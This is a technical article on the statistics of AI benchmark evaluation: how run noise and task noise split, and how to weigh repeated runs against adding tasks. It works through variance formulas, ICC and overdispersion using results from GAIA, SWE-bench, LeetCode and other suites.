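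A few tasks can supply most of a suite's run noise. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran 29 tasks five times each with the model configuration Astra Max, using a graded score instead of pass or fail. Four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs. Without those four, the estimated run variance would have been about a third as large. The 95% interval for the typical standard deviation within a task ran from 0.090 to 0.209, so the required number of runs was uncertain by a factor of more than five. A new suite contains none of the old near-threshold tasks, and nobody knows how many it has of its own until someone runs it.

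### The same models on easier and harder questions

No published study appears to have tested the planning mistake directly, by measuring run variance on a saturated suite, using it to plan the evaluation of a harder one, and checking the resulting error. The warning rests on the mathematics above and on indirect measurements.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether variance changes with difficulty. It ran one agent three times on easy, medium and hard problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. With so few runs, it presents its standard deviations as descriptive. The 95% interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate, which is far too wide to test for a change.

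The experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues are more useful because they include 64 runs of most models on every question. They used two suites, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's questions require reasoning and tools, and have three levels of difficulty. The 53 Level 1 questions need at most five steps and one tool, the 86 Level 2 questions need five to ten steps and several tools, and the 26 Level 3 questions can need any number of steps. FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, and the experiments used a random sample of 50 of its 824 questions. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers. Any attempt that took more than 120 seconds counted as a failure.

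The paper gives the accuracy, the between-task variance and the ICC for two models with web search. The total variance is the between-task variance divided by the ICC, and the run variance is the total minus the between-task variance. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the total is 0.160/0.629 = 0.254, so the run variance is 0.254 − 0.160 = 0.094. The last three columns below come from this calculation.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Run variance | Standard deviation of one full run (points) | Full runs for a standard error of 1 point |
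|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 6.0 | 36 |

From Level 1 to Level 3, GPT-5's run variance rose from 0.054 to 0.094, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.078 to 0.044. GPT-4o failed nearly everything on Level 3, and a success rate near zero limits run variance just as a rate near 100% does. The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the suite. Level 3 has half as many questions as Level 1, so GPT-4o needs slightly more runs there despite its lower run variance.

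If an evaluator had planned GPT-5's Level 3 runs from its run variance on Level 1, they would have planned 21 full runs instead of 36, and the standard error would have been 1.3 points instead of 1. Using GPT-4o's run variance on the same Level 3 questions would have been worse, giving 17 runs and a standard error of about 1.5 points. The variance can therefore be wrong by a factor of about two when only the model changes. These errors are small compared with the one in the worked example because none of these scores is close to 100%.

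*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that results vary most on complex tasks that involve several applications and least on simple operations in one application. It attributes this to longer tasks having more decision points at which two attempts can diverge. That is plausible for tasks the agent sometimes completes. But if an agent never completes a task, its attempts can all diverge and still all be recorded as fails. GPT-4o's low run variance on Level 3 fits this pattern.

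### A higher ICC did not mean fewer runs

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the Level 3 results differently. The ICC rose from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, and they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. They also recommend trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC improves with it.

The reported figures imply that the run variance more than doubled, from 0.044 to 0.094. The ICC still rose because the between-task variance grew about eightfold, from 0.019 to 0.160. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its results hardly varied between questions, while GPT-5 consistently answered some correctly and failed others. Despite the higher ICC, GPT-5 would need more repeats than GPT-4o because its run variance is larger.

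On FRAMES, the ICC fell instead, from 0.735 for GPT-4o with search, which scored 63.5%, to 0.496 for GPT-5 with search, which scored 77.3%. The implied run variance rose again, from 0.063 to 0.089. So in both comparisons the newer model was more accurate and had more run noise, but the ICC rose in only one.

The ICC also does not show whether an accuracy gain is real. With 64 runs per question, the 13.8-point gain on the 50 FRAMES questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points from run noise, so GPT-5 is clearly better on those questions even though its ICC is lower. Whether the gain would hold on other FRAMES questions depends on task noise. Testing that requires a paired comparison, which the published averages do not allow.

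The paper also gives a pooled standard-error formula, which would be wrong here whether or not the interval is meant to include task noise. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the formula gives a 95% interval of ± 2.4 points. The interval is ± 1.5 points for the 26 fixed questions and about ± 16 points in the paper's own results, which include task noise.

### Why the ICC seemed to need up to 32 runs

Mustahsan and colleagues also recalculated the ICC with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 runs per question to see when it settled. They report that 8 to 16 runs are enough for structured tasks, including GAIA Levels 1 and 2, and that complex reasoning needs 32 or more. They offer these numbers as a guide for setting evaluation budgets.

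Most of the change probably comes from their formula. They estimate between-task variance from the spread of the observed task averages, without subtracting the run noise that remains in those averages. With T runs, the estimate is therefore too large by $V_{run}/T$ on average, and the ICC becomes approximately

$$\frac{V_{task}+V_{run}/T}{V_{task}+V_{run}/T+V_{run}}.$$

This expression starts too high and falls as T grows, even if the model and the questions stay exactly the same. Taking the 64-run result as the reference and correcting it for its own small bias gives these predictions for Level 3:

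| Runs per question | GPT-4o: predicted ICC | GPT-4o: reported ICC | GPT-5: predicted ICC | GPT-5: reported ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.382 | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| 8 | 0.353 | 0.341 | 0.643 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.635 | 0.631 |
| 32 | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.631 | 0.631 |

The match is close on this level and the other two. GPT-4o's estimate takes longest to settle on Level 3 because its run variance there is more than twice its variance between questions, so leftover noise makes up a large part of the estimate. The authors describe the fall as regression to the mean and correctly note that estimates from only a few runs overstate the variance between questions. But subtracting $\hat V_{run}/R$, as in the opening section's corrected estimator, removes this bias with two or more runs. Estimates from two runs of 26 questions would still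 be noisy, but not too high on average.

The 8, 16 and 32 runs are therefore not requirements for other suites, nor are they the number of runs needed to estimate the score precisely. For a standard error of 1 point, GPT-5 needs about 7 full runs on Level 2 and 36 on Level 3. A suite with four times as many similar questions would need a quarter as many runs.

### Changes of settings

Settings can change the run variance even when the tasks and the model stay the same. Wang compared results on CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand short programs, at two values of the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In comparisons between models, task noise was larger than run noise at a temperature of 0.2 but smaller at 0.8. The total noise stayed about the same, so an evaluator who looked only at the spread of single results would not have noticed the change.

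Question format also affects measured variance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten small language models that differed only in their random starting values and tested them on the more than 14,000 questions of MMLU in two formats. The standard deviation of the ten models' scores was 0.57 points in the standard format, where the model chooses a letter from A to D, and 0.22 points in the other, where the model is scored on the text of the answers. This is variation between separately trained models, not between runs of one model, so the figures cannot be used to plan runs. But they show that a change of format alone can change a measured variance by a factor of nearly seven.

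The evidence from coding agents is harder to interpret. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation between full runs of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature. They calculate that an evaluator would need 8 runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation and 51 at the highest for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement. But each standard deviation is estimated from only ten full-run scores, so its relative error is about 24%, and twelve estimates of the same true value could differ this much by chance.

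Individual task results again give a better estimate of variance than total scores do. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip tasks and five runs, Wang found that the variance estimate from total scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual tasks. The difference between DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 in mixed results is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the gap between their standard deviations.

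Changing the test data can also make the spread between runs smaller without making a comparison easier. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of nine combinations of agent and model 52 times. They scored the resulting programs first on flights from 2006 and later on flights from 2007. The spread between runs halved on the 2007 data, although the programs were the same. But the larger model's advantage shrank even more, from somewhat less than one standard deviation between runs to 0.44 standard deviations, so detecting it would take roughly three to four times as many runs on the 2007 data.

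*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on realistic assignments, avoided the ceiling by measuring noise with GLM-5.1. It chose this mid-range model because it could complete many of the assignments but was unreliable enough to expose the variation. Over five runs, GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. This is a good way to find the assignments on which agents are unreliable, but it does not give the run variance of a stronger model, which might pass most of those 16 every time.

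### What can carry over?

The strongest case for a general rule comes from Wang. In comparisons between similar models, the total variance of the difference was close to m(1 − m) on most suites, where m is the accuracy of one of the models. Wang explains this with a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With the parameters m and 1 − m, it describes a suite on which many success rates are near 0 or 1 and fewer are in the middle. The average run variance then works out as

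$$V_{run} = \frac{m(1-m)}{2},$$

which corresponds to an ICC of 0.5. Two similar models each contribute this amount, and together they give the observed m(1 − m).

For a suite of 50 tasks with an expected score of 50%, this rule gives 25 full runs for a standard error of 1 point. The rule is a much better starting point than the variance from a saturated suite, but the share of run variance differs widely between models and suites. In the GAIA results it was between 23% and 70% of m(1 − m). The measurements in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* imply a range from about 5% to 42% for 16 models on the same 99 coding problems, with a median near 25%. On the 50-task suite, shares from 5% to 70% would require 3 to 35 full runs.

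The rule therefore errs more often towards too many runs than too few. Wang describes an exception. When a model guesses on a multiple-choice suite, every question has about the same success rate, so nearly all the variance is run variance. With four options, m is 0.25 and the run variance is 0.1875, twice what the rule gives. A very hard multiple-choice suite can therefore be noisy at a score where a suite with open answers would be steady. Wang also found that stronger models tend to divide suites more sharply into tasks they pass and tasks they fail, which would make the rule overestimate the runs needed by more for newer models. GPT-5 fits that tendency on GAIA but not on FRAMES.

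Even the upper limit m(1 − m) holds only if the results of different tasks in a run are independent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) analysed 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a suite of 95 tool-use tasks marked by an AI judge that rewrites its criteria each time. The average score was 69.4%. If task results were independent, the standard deviation between full runs would be at most 4.7 points, but the observed value was 5.4. Chance could explain the excess if all the tasks had nearly the same success rate. If their difficulty varied as usual, it is more likely that something affected many tasks in the same run.

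Madaan and colleagues found that variance stayed roughly constant as their models' scores rose during training, and suggested that the estimates might hold for models trained for longer. This gives some support for reusing a variance, but the models were still far from the ceiling on the three suites for which they show this. On the science questions of ARC-C, the final score was about 40%, and guessing would give 25%. The standard deviation implied by p(1 − p) grows by only 13% over that range, so we would expect a roughly constant spread. It falls by 72% as the score rises from 50% to 98%.

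Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives the best evidence that pilot data can predict a later spread. The study is about groups of related problems, such as several versions of one exercise, and asks how much the spread of the score grows when an evaluator draws the same number of problems from fewer sources. The textbook answer is that the standard deviation grows by the factor

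$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where k is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. This ρ is also an intraclass correlation, but its groups are sources of problems, not repeated runs of one task.

Qiu tested the prediction on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics exercises built from templates with changing names and numbers. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from templates based on 15 original questions and checked the prediction on templates based on the other 85. With that ρ, the textbook formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52.

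The textbook formula's prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The comparison set of 100 templates was a large part of the available pool, which made its spread unusually small. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49, almost exactly the measured value. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions. Predictions from a single division had errors from −13% to +16%, which is still accurate enough for planning.

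On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project count as related, Qiu used the public results of 10 earlier submissions to predict how much the spread would grow for 119 others. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median submission. Individual submissions differed much more, with correlations from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90%. For 40 tasks from two projects, the spread grew by a factor of 1.13 or less for a quarter of the submissions and by 1.37 or more for another quarter. Qiu therefore calls the prediction a planning number for a typical submission, and does not claim that a correlation estimated for one model can be used to plan another's evaluation.

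Both of Qiu's tests kept the difficulty the same. The SWE-bench predictions used the same 500 tasks, and the GSM-Symbolic pilots had about the same mix of easy, medium and hard templates as the later evaluation. Also, the quantity that carried over was a ratio between two spreads, not the run variance itself. Such proportions may be steadier than variances when difficulty changes, since templates accounted for 74% to 84% of the variance in success rates at each of the three difficulty levels. But this evidence comes from one small mathematics model, and none of the pilots consisted only of easy templates.

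## When do more runs help, and when are more tasks needed?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model would do on new tasks like those in a suite. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score is $(V_{task}+V_{run}/R)/N$. More runs shrink the run noise and leave the task noise as it was, so the variance can't fall below $V_{task}/N$ however often the model repeats the suite. Dividing the variance at one run per task by this limit gives the *maximum gain from repetition*:

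$$\frac{V_{task}+V_{run}}{V_{task}} = 1+\frac{V_{run}}{V_{task}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

For the opening section's example suite, with success rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this is 1 + 0.1075/0.1269 = 1.85. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs narrow the interval by 1 − 1/√1.85, or 26%. Unlimited runs of 100 such tasks give the same precision as one run each of 185 such tasks. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, because two runs per task remove half of the variance from run noise and five remove 80%.

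Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise in the average score. Run noise falls because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel. Mustahsan and colleagues correctly recommend more tasks to better estimate the variance between tasks and more trials to better estimate the variance within them, but this recommendation leaves out the effect of extra tasks on run noise.

If the evaluator only cares about the fixed suite, there is no maximum gain, because run noise is then the only noise.

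Near the ceiling, the maximum gain can take almost any value, even for models with the same score. Suppose two models both score 98%. If the first passes each task 98% of the time, it has no between-task variance, so repeats are as good as new tasks and the gain has no limit. If the second always passes 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other two, its maximum gain is 1 and repeating the suite wastes money.

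### The price of a task

How many runs are best depends on what a new task costs. Let $c_{task}$ be the cost of adding one task to the suite and $c_{run}$ the cost of one run. A budget B pays for N tasks with R runs each when $B = N(c_{task}+R\,c_{run})$. Solving this for N and putting it into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_{task}V_{task} + c_{run}V_{run} + R\,c_{run}V_{task} + \frac{c_{task}V_{run}}{R}\right).$$

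Only two of the terms depend on R. The term $R\,c_{run}V_{task}$ grows with R, because money spent on repeats no longer pays for tasks. The term $c_{task}V_{run}/R$ shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{run}\,c_{task}}{V_{task}\,c_{run}}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues give this formula for language model evaluations. The approach comes from *generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement in which researchers measure how much each source of variation contributes, then decide what to collect more of. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, applies the theory to tasks and graders. According to the chapter, the right remedy depends on the dominant source of variation, and adding tasks doesn't help when the real problem is that graders disagree.

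The table below uses the example's mix of success rates and a budget equal to the cost of 2,000 runs. In the middle columns, a new task costs as much as 20 runs, so R* is √(0.847 × 20), or about 4. In the last two columns, new tasks are free.

| Runs per task | Tasks, if each costs 20 runs | 95% interval (points) | Tasks, if free | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | ± 9.7 | 2,000 | ± 2.1 |
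| 2 | 90 | ± 8.8 | 1,000 | ± 2.6 |
| 4 | 83 | ± 8.4 | 500 | ± 3.4 |
| 10 | 66 | ± 9.0 | 200 | ± 5.1 |
| 20 | 50 | ± 10.1 | 100 | ± 7.1 |

When new tasks are freely available, one run per task is always best. Each new task helps average out differences in task difficulty as well as the randomness between runs, while repeating a task helps only with the randomness.

An evaluator can add tasks instead of repeating them when a suite has more tasks than the budget covers. Someone who can pay for 2,000 single-question runs on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions, should pick 2,000 different questions at random. But AIME25 has only 30 problems, so after one full run an evaluator can only repeat them. It therefore makes sense that Artificial Analysis runs AIME25 ten times and MMLU-Pro once.

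Most suites of agent tasks are closer to AIME25. Wang notes that the leading suites often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Adding a task means writing it, building an automatic test and checking that the test accepts correct solutions. Coding problems also have to be new, or the models may have seen the answers in training.

### Five runs of 99 coding problems

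Zhou and colleagues measured the maximum gain for 16 models from five providers. They took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode on 22 March 2026, asked each model for a Python solution, and submitted it to the site's own judge. Only an "Accepted" verdict counted as a pass. Each model got every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a shorter one, at a temperature of 0.3. Five requests for one problem returned nothing, so the researchers dropped that problem for all models, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs. The medians below exclude two models that had inconsistent settings.

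With the detailed prompt, the median maximum gain was 1.34. (The paper calls this quantity a "variance ceiling", which is unrelated to the ceiling effect.) Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the median model's interval by 14%, about as much as 34 extra problems would. The five runs had already achieved most of that narrowing, and further runs could narrow the interval by only another 3%, however many were added. The maximum gain ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, and with the shorter prompt the median was 1.29.

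Repeating the runs helped so little because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for 80% of the problems, and only the other 20% contributed to the measured run noise.

The four models that scored above 80% had some of the highest maximum gains, from 1.51 to 1.71. Their run variance was typical, but they reliably failed few problems, so their between-task variance was low, at 0.08 to 0.09 compared with 0.14 to 0.22 for the other twelve models. On this suite, repeated runs therefore became relatively more useful as models approached the ceiling, even though overall noise was lower.

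Pooling runs as if they were independent can badly misstate the uncertainty. For GPT-4.1's 495 runs, pooling gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct width is 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set. For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. In simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the model's true average on the wider population only 60% to 72% of the time.

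More runs per problem make this mistake worse. When used for new problems, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of about √(1 + (R − 1) × ICC), where R is the number of runs per problem. At the median ICC of 0.744, this factor is 2.0 for five runs and would be 6.9 for 64 runs.

With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were unresolved, including every pair among the top three. The three resolved gaps were between 6.9 and 8.3 points, and the widest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. A reader who only wants to know which model did better on the 99 problems themselves can trust much more of the ranking, because the paper's run variances imply that about nine of the 15 pairs differ significantly on that set.

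Zhou and colleagues put the ratio of run variance to between-task variance at 0.28, from the medians of the two components. Five runs per problem would then be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as about 88 runs. They also say that repetition starts to pay once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, because R* is then above 1. But an evaluator can't do 1.2 runs. Two runs beat one only when

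$$\frac{c_{task}}{c_{run}} > \frac{2V_{task}}{V_{run}},$$

which here means that a problem has to cost more than about 7 runs.

Getting R* slightly wrong does little harm. If each problem actually cost ten times as much as assumed, the best number of runs would be about 16, and using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If each problem cost a tenth as much as assumed, five runs would be too many and would widen the interval by 9%.

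Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this suite is to measure the two kinds of noise, which is impossible with a single run. They tested how well a short pilot does this by using two or three runs on half the problems to estimate the maximum gain, then checking the estimate against the other half. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.27. Even with five runs on both halves, the error was 0.16 because the halves contained different problems. The estimated between-task variance was never negative in the pilots.

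These errors are large given that the typical maximum gain is only 0.34 above 1. A pilot like this can show that repetition would help little, but it can't reliably distinguish a maximum gain of 1.2 from one of 1.5. With two runs of all 99 problems, the 95% interval for the maximum gain was still 0.54 wide for the median model. A rough estimate of the variance ratio is often good enough to choose between runs and tasks, because R* depends on the ratio's square root and small errors in R* do little harm.

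The 1.34 comes from one suite at one temperature, and Zhou and colleagues don't offer it as a general value. The temperature, 0.3, is below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies that sample many solutions per problem, and higher temperatures usually increase run noise. The problems also divided into ones a model could do and ones it couldn't, and a suite with more problems of middling difficulty would have a higher maximum gain.

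### Larger gains on other suites

Zhang and colleagues published standard errors that allow a rough check. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and give the standard error for a single answer per question and for 50 answers at a temperature of 0.7. The squared ratio of the two errors approximates the maximum gain:

| Suite | Questions | Implied maximum gain, lowest to highest of four models |
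|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 12,187 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 1.7 to 4.0 |

The approximation isn't exact because the single answers came from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and their scores differed a little from those of the sampled answers. But the differences between suites are too large for that to matter much. For Ministral 8B on MuSR, 50 runs halved the standard error from 1.82 to 0.91 points. Getting the same improvement without more runs would take about 2,300 new questions.

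The ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA imply a similar range, from 1.3 for GPT-5 on Level 1 to 3.3 for GPT-4o on Level 3. Stanford AIMS Lab expects little run noise on right-or-wrong questions, because most models answer them the same way each time. This expectation holds much better for Zhou and colleagues' coding problems than for MuSR, where success rates were spread widely between 0 and 1. Guessing may partly explain this spread, because MuSR is multiple-choice.

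In all but a few of these cases, the maximum gain is below 2, which means task noise is larger than run noise for a single model's score.

### Two models on the same tasks

Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He measured the noise in the *difference* between two models on the same tasks, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. At ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, run noise was usually larger than task noise.

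On MATH500, the standard error from task noise was typically less than half of that from run noise, so the maximum gain for such a comparison is more than 1 + 2², or 5. On HumanEval, a suite of 164 short programming problems, Wang gives these typical figures for models that score about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
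| Separate error bars, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Separate error bars, many runs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, many runs averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the error by about a third. Doing both reduces it by a factor of three or more, because pairing removes most of the task noise and averaging reduces the remaining run noise. An evaluator who averages many runs but still uses separate error bars does not benefit from this added precision.

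The effect was strongest for two models that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from task noise was only about one sixth of that from run noise, which implies a maximum gain of 37. The difference between the two models was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the answers from five consecutive checkpoints. This increase by a factor of 2.1 matches what the variance formula predicts if five checkpoints count as five runs.

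Temperature can reverse the result. In Wang's CRUXEval comparisons, the maximum gain was below 2 at a temperature of 0.2 and above 2 at 0.8. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores, but on CRUXEval this turned noise that repeated runs can remove into noise that they can't.

### The Beta model

Wang's Beta model from the previous section explains most of the HumanEval table. In this model, the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the average score. When m = 0.5, the distribution implies that about 41% of tasks have a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13% have one between 0.4 and 0.6.

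If two models have the same success rate on each task, the task noise cancels in their difference. For 164 tasks and m = 0.5, the Beta model predicts standard errors of 5.5, 3.9, 3.9 and 0 points for the four rows. The first three match the table, but the last is 1 to 2 points in practice because real models don't have identical success rates.

A beta distribution can also have other parameters, a and b. The smaller their sum, the more sharply the tasks divide into ones the model passes and ones it fails. The ICC of a beta distribution is 1/(1 + a + b), so the maximum gain for a single model is simply

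$$1 + a + b.$$

Wang's model assumes a + b = 1 and has a maximum gain of 2. Zhou and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the success rates of each AI model they tested, and a + b ranged from 0.04 for Qwen-Turbo to 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every AI model's success rates were therefore more divided between high and low than Wang's rule assumes.

Wang grouped models by accuracy and found that the sum a + b tended to be smaller in the more accurate groups, meaning that stronger models tended to have more divided success rates. Zhou and colleagues' fits show the opposite pattern, with sums of 0.50 to 0.69 for the four models above 80% and 0.04 to 0.14 for the three below 45%.

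Differences in method could explain this. Wang combined the answers of all models in a group before fitting, so disagreement between models looks like inconsistency within one model, and weak models may disagree with each other more. The weak models in the LeetCode study also ran at a low temperature on problems where guessing is nearly useless, so they failed the same problems every time. A stronger model won't necessarily need fewer runs.

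### Why both results can be right

The two studies answer different questions, and a table on Wang's project page has figures for both questions on the same suites. The typical standard errors for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, are below, in points. The run noise and maximum gain are calculated from the other figures.

| | One model's score | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
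| Task noise | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Run noise | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Maximum gain from repetition | about 1.5 | about 75 |

Variation in task difficulty causes most of the error in a single model's score. It largely cancels when two similar models are compared, but the run noise of both models remains in the difference. SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, shows the same pattern, with a maximum gain from more runs of about 1.5 for one model's score and 36 for the difference between two models.

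The figure of 75 is probably too high for comparing unrelated models. The public SWE-bench leaderboard has only one answer per task, so the split must come from other data, which may come mostly from closely related models such as training checkpoints.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how the variance splits between runs and tasks for pairs of models, but their figures allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.1 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed ahead in 97.9% of their resampled data sets, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference. Subtracting the run noise leaves a between-task variance of about 0.085 for the difference. The two models' separate between-task variances add up to 0.40, so pairing removed almost four fifths of the task noise.

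The run variance of the difference is 0.098, slightly more than the task variance, and the maximum gain from repeated runs is about 2.2, compared with 1.37 and 1.14 for the two models separately. So even on Zhou and colleagues' data, with unrelated models and a low temperature, repetition is much more useful for a comparison than for a single score. But five runs captured most of the gain, and unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for this difference by only about 10% more. Zhou and colleagues would have needed more problems to resolve more of the ranking for new problems.

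The choice between more runs and more tasks matters much less when comparing similar models. Suppose the total number of runs is fixed, new tasks are free, and an evaluator does five runs per task instead of one. The interval would be twice as wide for the score of the median model in the LeetCode study, but only 3% wider for the difference between two models on SWE-bench Verified. Running more tasks once each is still the better design in both cases, but when comparing the two models, repeats are almost as good as new tasks and usually far cheaper.

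Averaging over many runs also isn't always the right way to compare models. In one of Wang's examples, two models have success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. Enough runs will make the difference statistically significant, although hardly any user would notice it. In another example, model A passes every question 10% of the time, while model B always passes half the questions and never passes the rest. B has the higher average, at 50%. But if a user can check answers reliably and try as often as they like, A will eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half.

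For average success rates, the better use of the budget depends on the question:

| Question | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|
| How well would this model do on new tasks? | More tasks with one run each; more runs only if new tasks are expensive or unavailable |
| How well does it do on exactly this suite? | More runs |
| Which of two similar models would do better on new tasks? | A paired comparison with more runs, until run noise is no larger than task noise; then more tasks |
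| Which of two very different models would do better on new tasks? | A paired comparison with a few runs per task; then more tasks |
| Which model does better on exactly this suite? | More runs |
| How much of the noise comes from runs and how much from tasks? | Two or three runs per task |

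## What if the runs are not independent?

The formulas so far hold only if every run of a given task is an independent draw with the same success rate. But evaluators usually start many runs together, using the same connection to the model, machines, prompt and grader, so a fault in any of these affects many runs at once.

A *session* is a group of runs made close together under the same conditions. Some of the conditions that affect a whole session change from one session to the next. When a model's provider is busy, answers arrive late, and an agent with a time limit gets fewer steps. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands, where slow responses and retries used up time meant for solving the problem. Parallel runs can also interfere with each other. According to the *Laguna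 M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), large evaluations easily hit the request limits of software download sites. Software packages, web pages and online services also change over time, and Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found 12 Terminal-Bench tasks affected by such changes since the suite's release. Causes like these make scores vary more between sessions than within one, so an evaluator who does all the runs in one evening sees too little of the variation.

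Other shared causes produce the same error every time and add no variation. If the evaluation software stores a model's first answer and returns it for every identical request, twenty runs provide no more information than one. (Providers' prompt caches don't cause this problem, because they store only the processed input and the model still writes a new answer.) A task that needs more memory than the evaluator allows will fail on every run. A judge model that rejects a correct answer because of its unusual form will probably reject it again. A prompt wording poorly suited to a model lowers its score in every run that uses it. If a judge wrongly fails a model on the same 4 tasks out of 100, the score is 4 points too low, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

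### Overdispersion

*Overdispersion* means that results vary more than independent draws predict. The usual model for it is the *beta-binomial distribution*. Suppose a task's success rate takes a new value in each session, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p). Within a session, the R runs are independent draws at that session's rate. The number of passes X then varies for two reasons. Chance within the session contributes R(1 − ρ)p(1 − p) on average, and the change of rate between sessions contributes R²ρp(1 − p). Together they give

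$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = R\,p(1-p)\,[1+(R-1)\rho].$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task in the same session. It is 0 for independent runs and 1 for copies of a cached answer. The factor in square brackets is the square of the one in Qiu's formula for related problems, with runs in a session in place of problems from a source. Dividing R by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

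$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 runs and ρ = 0.1, this is 20/2.9, or about 7. More runs in the same session can never bring it above 1/ρ, which is 10. New sessions can, as the table shows for 20 runs of a coin-flip task:

| Sessions × runs in each | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 6.9 | 19.0 |
| 2 × 10 | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| 4 × 5 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
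| 10 × 2 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 11.2 |

An evaluator with only one session can't detect this dependence, because the runs inside it look like independent draws. In the example, the usual estimate of the standard error would be 10.6 points on average, a little over half the true value of 19.0.

### AIME 2025, Toolathlon and a security benchmark

Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They started from the Rasch model of ability and difficulty and replaced its independent draws with a beta-binomial distribution. A single parameter, κ, sets the overdispersion, with ρ = 1/(κ + 1), so the ρ of 0.1 above corresponds to a κ of 9.

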